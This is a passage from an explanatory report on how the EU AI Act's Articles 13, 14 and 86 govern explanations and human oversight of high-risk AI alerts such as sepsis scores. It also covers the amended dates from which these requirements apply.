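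The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 13 therefore does not require a feature attribution or any other particular explanation for every alert. A hospital might interpret a risk score properly from clear instructions and a known positive predictive value. But a provider would struggle to meet the requirement if its alert gave no indication of what the score meant.

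In the text of Article 14 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must enable the people overseeing the system "as appropriate and proportionate" to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and remain aware of automation bias. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a compliance guide, adds that they must be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it. An operator must therefore be able to reject an alert, but Article 14 does not require them to review the reasons for each alert before acting.

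The guide recommends testing explanations with the people who will use them, because they may lack the knowledge an explanation assumes. Awareness of automation bias may also do little by itself, since a nurse who knows about it may still have too many patients to check every alert. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

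The European Commission's *Article 86* is the only one of these articles that gives anyone a right to an explanation of an individual decision, and it gives that right to the person affected rather than the operator. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but need not show how the model calculated its score. The explanation comes too late to help the operator decide.

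Article 86 applies only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and it excludes those used in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. AlgoSoc adds that it applies only where EU data protection law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Many sepsis systems would be high-risk because they are medical devices, which come under Annex I. A patient treated after a sepsis alert could not use Article 86 unless the system also fell under Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage.

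Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the new dates may not apply to it.

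Many alerts fall outside both sets of rules. The FDA guidance covers only software for health professionals, and Annex III does not list volcano monitoring or ordinary weather forecasting. An observatory therefore has to decide for itself which alerts its staff may act on immediately, which they must check first, and who may order an evacuation.
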